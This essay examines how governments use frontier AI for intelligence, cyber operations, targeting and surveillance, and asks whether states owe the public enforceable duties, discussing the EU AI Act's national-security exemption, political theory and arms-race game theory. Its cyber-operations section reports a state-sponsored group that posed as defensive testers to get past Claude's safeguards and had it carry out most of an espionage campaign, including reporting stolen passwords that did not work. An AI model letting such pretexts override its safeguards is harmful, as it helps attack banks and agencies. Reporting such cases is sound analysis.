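# How states use advanced AI for strategic advantage, and what they owe the public

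## The claim that states owe the public no binding duties over AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments now use these models in intelligence, war, cyber operations and economic policy, and European Union law applies to them unevenly. A company that releases a frontier model in the EU must let officials inspect it and can be fined if it refuses. The same law does not cover a ministry that uses the model only for defence.

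Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able since 2 August 2026 to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds listed in the European Commission's *Article 101* include withholding documents and denying the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. Some concerned safety and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published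 summaries of their training data.

Whether the Act applies to the ministry's system depends on how the ministry uses it. The Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The EU's legislators justified this exemption in *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, on the grounds that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force and that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If the ministry uses its system for policing or another civilian purpose, the Act applies. The company that sells the model on the open market keeps its own obligations in either case.

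National security is, roughly, the protection of a state and its population against armed attack, espionage, sabotage and comparable threats. The term's boundaries are vague. The AI Act covers policing and public security but not national security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that they are difficult to tell apart. Strategic advantage is a lasting gain in one state's military, intelligence, technological or economic power relative to its rivals. Two states that adopt the same model at the same speed may both work faster without either gaining an advantage. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that states could gain or lose power depending on how they harness and manage AI.

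Some observers conclude that governments seeking strategic advantage from advanced AI owe the public few or no duties that anyone outside government can enforce. Whether they are right depends first on what counts as a duty.

### What counts as a duty

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld set out to separate. In *Hohfeld on Rights*, Hohfeld (1919) holds that every duty corresponds to a claim held by someone else. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, then Y owes X a duty to stay off, and both statements describe the same relation.

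In Hohfeld's terms, a person has a privilege to do something when they owe no duty to refrain. In his example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X to eat it if he can, without promising to stay out of his way. X wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and the owners do not wrong him by holding on to the dish. If X instead owns the salad and has contracted with Y never to eat it, he loses the privilege towards Y but keeps it towards everyone else. Privileges and duties hold between particular parties, so the statement that a defence ministry "has no duty" is incomplete unless it specifies under which law and towards whom. The ministry has a privilege under the AI Act, but it may still owe duties under a constitution or a treaty.

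Two further relations concern changes to rules. A power is the legal ability to alter someone's legal position, and an immunity is protection against such a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* uses free speech as an example of an immunity, since part of that right is that legislators lack the power to remove it. An executive rule is a memorandum, directive or policy that a government issues to its own agencies and can change without the legislature. It gives the public no comparable immunity.

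Under Hohfeld's analysis, any supposed duty over AI can be tested by asking whom it binds, who holds the matching claim, and who can enforce it. From here on, an "enforceable duty" means a requirement that someone owes to a party who can make a court or other independent body apply it.

| Case | Whom it binds | Who holds the claim | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y must stay off X's land | Y | X | X, through a court |
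| AI Act rules for model providers | The company | No individual member of the public | The Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |
| A ministry's purely military use, under the AI Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| An executive rule on an agency's use of AI | The agency | Usually nobody outside government | The executive, which can also withdraw it |

The company does less well on these tests than the opening contrast suggests. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the public complaints tool does not cover model providers' obligations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Firms that build products on a model can complain to the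 Commission about its provider, and insiders can report anonymously, but an ordinary resident cannot file a complaint about those obligations. The company faces an outside enforcer and the ministry does not, but the Act gives the public no claim against either.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought it matters whether duties are owed to the people they protect, even if the enforcer does its job. He imagined a legal system whose just and reasonable duties protected everyone but were not owed to the people they protected. Those people might live well, but they could never demand good treatment as their due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg thought the standing to make such demands was bound up with human dignity. A regulator can also decline to act, and people who hold no claim cannot then act in its place.

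Having a claim does not guarantee a full remedy either. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada found that the government of Newfoundland had violated the equality rights of women it paid less than their male colleagues, but the court upheld a partial and belated remedy because of the province's dire finances. Courts could also let a government's other needs limit the remedy for claims against security agencies.

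### Legal duty, political accountability and moral duty

Governments without an enforceable duty may still face consequences. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, and that body need not be a court. A minister who loses office after a parliamentary inquiry has been held accountable, whether or not anybody had a legal claim. Public pressure is less formal but can also have an effect. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks's book on secret government AI describes two cases in which public pushback led an agency to change its plans, as Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center notes in her review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025).

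A moral duty can exist without any institution. Law can confer rights that are morally indefensible and fail to recognise claims that are morally sound. So the lack of a statute stopping an intelligence agency from running its own citizens' messages through a frontier model does not settle whether the agency may morally do so. People's weighty interest in how their government uses AI is at most a reason to create a legal right to control that use, though it is just as common to assume that the interest already gives them one.

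Much of the public argument about AI and the state fails to distinguish legal duties from moral ones. When officials answer critics by saying that a programme is lawful, they may leave a moral objection unanswered.

### What political theory says a ruler owes

Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign can act wickedly but cannot, strictly speaking, wrong a subject. In his account, people escape a condition of war by agreeing with one another to authorise a sovereign, which may be one person or an assembly. The sovereign makes no agreement with them, and in the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution* Hobbes argues that it could not have done so. It could not contract with the people as a whole, because they are not a single body until they have a sovereign. Separate contracts with each subject would be void, because every subject has authorised whatever the sovereign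 does, and any supposed breach would be the complainant's own act. Also, if ruler and subject disagreed about whether the ruler had kept the bargain, no judge could settle the matter and they would be back to fighting. The sovereign also decides for itself what peace and defence require.

In a later chapter, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, Hobbes still holds that the law of nature obliges the sovereign to secure the people's safety, by which he means the contentments of life as well as bare survival. But the sovereign answers for this duty only to God, so although it passes the first of the three tests, subjects cannot enforce it.

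Constitutional states gave up half of this view when they set up courts to hear claims against the government. Hobbes would have thought this reckless, because he blamed the English civil war on the opinion that sovereign powers were divided between King, Lords and Commons. His argument still describes the modern state fairly well in security matters that judges decline to decide.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke argues that legislators cannot foresee everything, so where the law gives no direction, the executive may use its power for the good of society until the legislature can conveniently assemble and provide for the case. This discretion, which Locke called prerogative, is probably the best philosophical support for leaving governments room to act with a technology that changes faster than statutes do. But Locke limited it to serving the good of society and to the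 period before the legislature can act. The second limit works only if the legislature eventually learns what the executive has been doing.

A third answer treats the state as a fiduciary, which, like a trustee or guardian, holds power over other people's affairs and must use it on their behalf. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, trace the idea back to Cicero and find it again in James Madison and in US Supreme Court judgments of the 1870s. They also count Hobbes among its forerunners, since his sovereign acts in the name of every subject. They hold that a state's action is legitimate only if it can be interpreted as taken in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to the state's power. By that standard, secrecy alone does not make an AI programme illegitimate, but a programme would be illegitimate if it used part of the population only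 as a means to the security of the rest.

The theory gives people claims against the state, which Hobbes's account did not. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009), in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, argue that human rights correspond to the state's duty to provide equal security under the rule of law, and that noncitizens under the state's power hold these rights too. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2012), in *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law*, argue that this duty continues when a government declares an emergency. They make this argument against Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that emergencies expose the limits of constitutional government.

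Two law professors, Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob, objected that a true fiduciary must care about the beneficiary for the right reasons, whereas much of public law, especially international law, does not depend on motive. Criddle and Fox-Decent answered that private fiduciary law mostly judges conduct too. The economic account that dominates American scholarship, for instance, treats fiduciary duties as default contract terms that guard against self-dealing. In their view, a state should be judged by its public justification, and officials' private motives are irrelevant. This answer seems right about trustees, and it avoids guessing what officials think. But it makes the theory depend on public justification, which is hard to give for a classified programme. The theory also establishes what is owed and to whom, but a court is still needed to enforce those duties.

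### The argument in six premises

The case against governments can be set out as follows.

1. Rivalry between states rewards those that use frontier AI freely and penalises those that hold back.
2. AI laws contain national-security exemptions, clauses that take military, defence or intelligence uses out of their reach.
3. The rules that do cover such uses are mostly executive rules, and the governments that wrote them can revoke them.
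4. Legislatures see too little of secret AI programmes to correct them, and courts hear too few cases about them.
5. AI companies and international law do not fill the gap.
6. Governments used to need their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave them a practical reason for restraint. AI may weaken that dependence.

The conclusion is that states seek strategic advantage from frontier AI while owing the public few or no enforceable duties over how they do it. This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers named here defends all six premises, and several would reject the strongest form of the conclusion.

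RAND's Pavel and colleagues describe how the rivalry in the first premise could arise. In one of their four scenarios from 2023, which are not forecasts, the US government takes control of AI development, and other governments start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. They also urge governments to regulate AI more broadly and build resilience against its harms, so one can accept that rivalry exists without accepting the rest of the argument. Rivalry alone also doesn't establish the premise. States compete better with AI that works, and a duty to test a system before fielding it might delay a state by some months but prevent a failure in combat.

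Vahan P. Roth, a finance and technology writer, holds a blunter form of the first two premises in *The many dangers of AI in state hands*, an opinion piece for GIS Reports. Roth calls the race between states apparently unstoppable and observes that politicians can exempt themselves from laws that bind citizens and companies. Roth also shares part of the fifth premise, doubting that AI companies will limit what they share with governments when subsidies and partnerships are at stake.

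Deeks is the main source for the third and fourth premises. Her phrase "double black box" describes AI whose workings are hard to understand, used inside government operations that are secret. In a passage that Patel quotes, she observes that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own use of national security AI in the United States. Yet she thinks the gap can be repaired, and proposes a statute through which Congress would restrict high-risk uses and require reports on them. Deeks and Patel differ in emphasis on the fifth premise. Deeks examines companies, allies and state governments as possible checks and is doubtful about international agreement. Patel expects even less of the companies, which have pushed to integrate AI into national security, but is more patient with international law. The treaty on civil and political rights took 18 years to draft after the Universal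 Declaration of Human Rights, and another ten to come into force.

The sixth premise goes back to Hobbes. Near the end of his chapter on the rights of sovereigns, he says that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects' vigour. He offers this as a reason not to fear a power that no subject can call to account. That reason would be much weaker if a state could draw its strength from machines instead. Roth has a related worry, that voting would lose its meaning once officials deferred to automated systems that leave no room for debate.

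Of the six premises, the second to fifth support the conclusion that states owe the public no binding duties. According to these four, each possible source of an enforceable duty provides none or almost none. The first explains why a government would use the freedom it has, and the sixth explains why the older, non-legal restraint might also fail. Even if the first and sixth were false, the legal gap would remain.

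The argument for this claim rules out possible sources of duty one by one, but it starts from AI laws and so can miss duties that come from other laws. Constitutions, privacy statutes and human rights treaties apply to governments without mentioning AI, and Verfassungsblog suggests that other laws may limit the effect of the EU's exemption. A single enforceable duty from any of these sources would disprove the claim that states owe the public none. The claim that they owe few is harder to refute, because it depends on how much of governments' actual use of AI those duties cover.

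### The view that governments are already accountable

Many people in government would say that accountability should come from the chain of command and internal oversight rather than from the courts. An analyst who uses a model answers to a supervisor, the supervisor to the head of the agency, and the head of the agency to a minister or president whom voters can remove. Each superior can give orders and dismiss those who disobey. Inside the agencies, lawyers, inspectors general and privacy offices check the work. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. An enforceable duty would bring in a judge who knows less than the agency and, in most countries, is unelected. It would also give anyone able to file a suit, including people acting for a rival state,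 a way to delay or expose an operation. Locke's case for discretion fits this view.

The view is stronger than critics tend to allow, because it describes real sanctions that officials fear, but it is less clear how well those sanctions work with AI. Patel points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined and does not specify who is accountable when a weapon causes unlawful damage. Privacy offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and the agencies' chief AI officers must both promote the technology and police it. Roth objects that officials already pass blame up the hierarchy and that opaque systems will make this easier. Roth sees public opposition strong enough to frighten people seeking election as the only realistic corrective. Defenders of elections rely on a similar mechanism, but Roth doubts that it will work, because many people like using AI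 themselves and dismiss the risks of its use by the state.

A state's power affects people who cannot vote in its elections, however well informed its voters are. In 2024 the United States used a surveillance programme under Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to target the communications of nearly 300,000 people. The programme targets foreigners abroad, who cannot vote in American elections, and courts do not approve the targets individually. It also collects messages that Americans send them. Even if a president answers fully to the electorate for the programme, and for any AI that sorts what it collects, he or she does not answer to the foreigners whose messages are collected.

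## How governments seek strategic advantage from frontier AI

### Intelligence and cyber operations

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read. A frontier model can translate intercepted messages, compare them with older reports and draft an assessment in minutes, so an agency that uses one well should notice more than its rivals, and sooner. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA used AI to produce a report with no human involvement, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, called the technology vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. The report's accuracy and its effect on decisions matter more to that lead than whether AI wrote it.

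The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA also tested 300 AI projects in a year, on tasks such as data processing and translation. Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, with humans still making the important decisions.

In cyber operations, a model can search software for flaws, write the code that exploits them and work on many targets at once. A state that finds a flaw this way can keep it secret for later use. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes the clearest public case. Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies. The operators disguised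 the attack as defensive testing to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded and some of the passwords Claude reported stealing did not work.

American officials have given less detail about their own operations. In *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, Otto (2026) reports that Ellis credited cyber intelligence with helping special forces find and seize the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. This is evidence that hacking is valuable, but AI's contribution remains unclear. The CIA's hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, plans to use more AI.

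### Military planning and targeting

The best evidence of a government using frontier AI in war comes from the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that the system now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy forces, and that when an operator marks a threat, it shows the commander ways to strike it.

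During the Iran campaign, Maven also included Claude. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which cites unnamed sources in the Washington Post, the combined system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and analysed the results of strikes. One source said it had turned weeks of battle planning into near-real-time decisions. The Pentagon has since moved Maven to other companies' models after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use.

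US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it used AI tools but declined to name them. Its spokesman told Bloomberg that the tools screen incoming data and generate "points of interest", while commanders choose the targets through a legal process (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). The human rights coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that such systems leave dangerously little separation between recommending a strike and carrying it out, because people tend to trust a machine's output.

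Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the Maven Smart System had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Another official said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, Harper (2026) reported in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Both officials were promoting the system, and their figures don't show how many of the targets the military would have found and struck without it.

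### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Militaries want such weapons mainly because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to their operators. Armies also don't need one trained pilot for each autonomous drone.

Ukraine came close to using weapons that select and attack targets without human action in June 2025, when it attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries. According to its security service, some drones lost their signal, then followed a planned route under AI control and attacked without further human action, though people had chosen their targets beforehand. Small drones run much simpler software than a frontier model, so autonomous weapons are more clearly part of the competition over military AI than of the one over frontier AI.

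The United States plans a military command for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The planning team must consult Congress about new purchasing powers by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January.

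Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by statute, which gives it a chance to attach conditions. But the memo also provides for Congress failing to legislate, in which case it says the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It is uncertain how much of the command Hegseth could build this way. The officials in charge evidently see Congress's consent as useful but at least partly dispensable.

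### Surveillance, science and industry

Mass surveillance used to require large numbers of police and informers. AI reduces the need for them by reading messages, recognising faces and linking travel, phone and police records. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes a user whom the company linked to the Chinese government. The user asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool that would use travel and police records to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The report doesn't establish that anyone built the tool. Domestic surveillance is also an odd kind of strategic advantage because, although it can catch a rival's spies, much of it protects a government from its own citizens.

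States can also seek advantage through science and industry, though this route is slower. A country gains both economic and military power when its researchers are the first to find new materials or medicines. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory put OpenAI models on a supercomputer for researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is far more ambitious. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data to AI models, so that AI agents can test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The mission's subjects include nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the comparison is an aspiration, and any advantage would take years to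 measure.

### The 2027 budget request and Congress

The administration's military funding request for fiscal year 2027 included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, which draws on the American budget documents, divides the $46 billion into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. It also lists $2.4 billion for classified "AI deterrence" programmes.

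The Pentagon calls the infrastructure programme "AI Arsenal". Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* that one official described it as a way to "build the strategic advantage we need". The government also has a practical reason to own the machines. James Mazol, a senior research official, said the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

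Both sums were part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority. Congress had not passed the package by early December 2026. House Republicans said it had no chance of passing without spending cuts, according to Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, and their party loses control of the House in January.

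The ordinary spending bills contain much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, according to its *Defense, 2027*. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee gave that group $1 billion. Even these amounts were not yet law. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that government funding was due to run out on 11 December and that congressional leaders were still negotiating a stopgap.

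Congress has delayed the most expensive part of the American plan without a court's help. This is real accountability, but the dispute was over how to pay for the plan. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators object that one-time money gives industry no stable signal, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous such package almost a year after Congress passed it. House Republicans worried about debt. Lawmakers can restrict a programme's budget for reasons like these without settling whom the government may use it to watch or target. The House defence bill addressed the public's interests a little more directly by requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

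The president has also been quicker to order the use of AI than to fund it. In June 2026 he ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum (NSPM-11) that calls for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". An $87.6 billion emergency request later that month contained no dedicated money for the software this would need, according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells such software, but his explanation is plausible: the armed forces buy most of it from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had depleted those accounts.

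### China's military AI and the distillation dispute

American officials justify much of this by pointing to China. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, reports that in 2020 the Chinese leadership made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, one of its aims for modernising the armed forces by 2035. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" connects its commercial AI sector to the military, and its laws compel companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. By contrast, an American company can refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did, though refusing does it some harm.

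In the white paper's example of actual use, researchers at Xi'an Technological University had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek generate military simulations without human help. This is university research, far from a system that proposes targets in a war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how well or badly its military AI would perform in one.

The two governments also disagree about how Chinese companies nearly caught up with American ones. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese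 officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

China's reply is partly right. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it when the purpose is to build a competitor. It is less clear how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American company loses some of its lead whenever it sells access to its best model.

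### The race as a two-state game

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In his view, the agency could not wait for an approach without risk. A simple game, with numbers made up for illustration, shows why a reasonable official might think so.

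Two rival governments, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to accelerate. Restraint means testing a system fully and accepting outside limits on its use, and acceleration means doing neither. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A accelerates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by accelerating and 3 by restraining. If B accelerates, A gets 1 by accelerating and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by accelerating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both accelerate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

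These payoffs include only what the governments care about. Acceleration may also harm people at home, for instance through wrongful surveillance, and a government that owes them no enforceable duty can ignore that harm. Suppose a court or other independent body makes each government bear the harm, which lowers its payoff by 2 whenever it accelerates.

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
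| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A accelerates | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A government now does better by restraining, scoring 3 rather than 2 if the other side restrains and 0 rather than −1 if it accelerates. Any deduction above 1 for accelerating would have the same effect, because without it a government gains only 1 by accelerating in either case. On this argument, the absence of the duty helps drive the race.

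A defence official would object that courts can bind only their own state. If A's government has to answer for harm to its public and B's does not, A shows restraint, B accelerates, and B gains 4 while A gains nothing. The objection is serious, but A's country may still be better off than before. When both accelerated, A's government counted a gain of 1 and ignored a harm of 2 to its public, so the country had a net loss of 1, whereas now it breaks even. The objection succeeds if falling behind would hurt the public more than the duty protects it, which could easily be true of a small state that fears invasion and is less obviously true of the United States.

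Elections can also make a government count some of the harm it would otherwise ignore. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterms. However, voters were judging a war, and AI was a small part of what they knew about it. Harm to foreigners is left out even with elections, because the calculation covers only a government's own public.

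### Whether governments really face this game

In the game, each government chooses once. In practice, governments choose repeatedly and can respond to each other's last choice. Suppose each shows restraint until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. The first to accelerate gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With the original payoffs, neither government gains by accelerating first as long as both value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That condition is not demanding, but each side also has to find out what the other is doing, which is difficult because both keep their programmes secret.

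The payoff of 4 for accelerating alone also depends on a lasting lead, and a lead of a few months in a product that others can buy is a weak basis for lasting power. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and concluded that the military should buy from several companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the same companies sell to customers abroad, and the Belfer Center's study group expects smaller states to license commercial models for military use because building their own would cost too much.

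Governments may gain a more lasting lead from things rivals can't buy, such as classified data, secure computers and staff who know how to use them. Even the Pentagon still falls short on this. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, which did not allow AI agents. A state that uses an older model well could gain more than one whose staff can barely access a better model.

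Some writers expect a much larger advantage. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of even a few months could grow into a large one, and the leader might reach a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes this possibility seriously but finds it far from clear that any state could achieve it. The leader would have to reduce the harm from a rival's retaliation to a level it could accept, which would be very hard against a state with nuclear missiles on submarines.

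Faster targeting does not necessarily win wars. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, has argued that a system that cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. But O'Connor reported that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few tankers dared use the Strait of Hormuz. By July the American commander had said that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By most accounts the targeting systems worked as intended, so the fault may lie with the war's aims. Still, in the largest test of AI targeting so far, the tactical gain did not lead to a strategic one.

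The name Hegseth chose for the team planning the drone command suggests the same thing. He called it Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Vincent notes that France still won the war, in about 1453.

### Whether restraint can bring an advantage

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor notes that American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations, and that reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.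 He proposes checking the results of each operation afterwards. These checks would protect civilians and help the military avoid wasting missiles on the wrong targets.

If haste makes a system unreliable, the incentives change. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because the system fails when its owner needs it, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each government then does best by copying the other. It gets 3 rather than 2 by showing restraint when its rival does, and 1 rather than 0 by accelerating when its rival does. Neither gains by breaking an agreement to show restraint, but each may still accelerate for fear that the other will, so each needs good information about its rival more than it needs speed.

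The need for allies' trust could further reduce the value of accelerating alone. States more readily share intelligence and connect their weapons with a partner whose systems they can rely on, and NATO already uses Maven for intelligence and surveillance. China's power to compel its companies to help its security services may similarly deter foreign buyers. It is reasonable to expect these effects, but there is little evidence for them. Allies also want protection, and some would probably accept a less scrupulous partner if it were clearly stronger.

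Patell and Guest make a different case for restraint, based on American self-interest. If rivals believed that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI, they might attack first to prevent it. The United States could lower that risk by committing in advance not to use such power to threaten their survival. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war. Their proposal would limit how a state uses its lead but would not ask it to slow down, so it supports only part of the restraint in the game.

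A government that promises restraint while it is weak will struggle to be believed, because it might break the promise once it is strong, and its leaders may change in the meantime. A public promise helps if breaking it would hurt the government, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. A promise that the next president could withdraw by memorandum would reassure a rival even less. A limit written into statute, which a court could enforce against the president, would be harder to abandon and so might be more useful to the government that accepted it.

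## National-security exemptions in AI law

A national-security exemption is a decision by lawmakers not to apply a law to an agency, which then owes nothing under that law and has nothing to justify. It differs from a waiver, by which an official sets aside a requirement that would otherwise apply and usually has to give a reason, which somebody can challenge later. It also differs from the absence of any rule, which may only mean that lawmakers never considered the question.

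The argument's second premise is that AI laws contain national-security exemptions. The best-known laws do, but their exemptions differ in scope, and some stop applying as soon as an agency lends its software to the police.

### The EU AI Act

According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts a system only "where and in so far" as it is marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog reports that negotiators agreed on this exclusion in the final stages of their talks.

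The exemption depends on the purpose a system serves, whoever operates it. A private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence service is covered, while a defence ministry that uses AI to hire civilian cooks probably is not. The European Commission's public summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which is slightly misleading because a system designed for supermarkets is exempt when an army uses it for defence.

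The word "exclusively" matters most when a system has several uses. *Recital 24* covers the main combinations.

| Original purpose | Other use | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or national security | None | No | Nobody |
| Military or national security | Policing or civilian work, even temporarily | Yes, to the other use | The body that puts it to the other use |
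| Both kinds from the start | None | Yes, but not to the security use | The provider |
| Civilian or policing | Military or national security | Not to the security use | Nobody, for that use |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives an example of a system with both police and national-security uses. A company sells software that recognises people at a distance, in real time, to police forces and security services. The company must make the product comply with the AI Act. The police may use it in public places only for a short list of purposes, such as finding specific victims or preventing a terrorist attack, and they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The Act requires no authorisation if an intelligence agency uses the same software to gather intelligence.

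A government can't exempt a programme just by calling it national security. The EU's Court of Justice has defined the term as covering activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. The definition does not cover road safety or the running of the courts. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly. However, the guidelines are not binding, and police forces as well as intelligence services handle terrorism.

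The national-security exemption in the EU's AI Act mentions only AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models used to build them. Companies' duties under the Act apply mainly to the models. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

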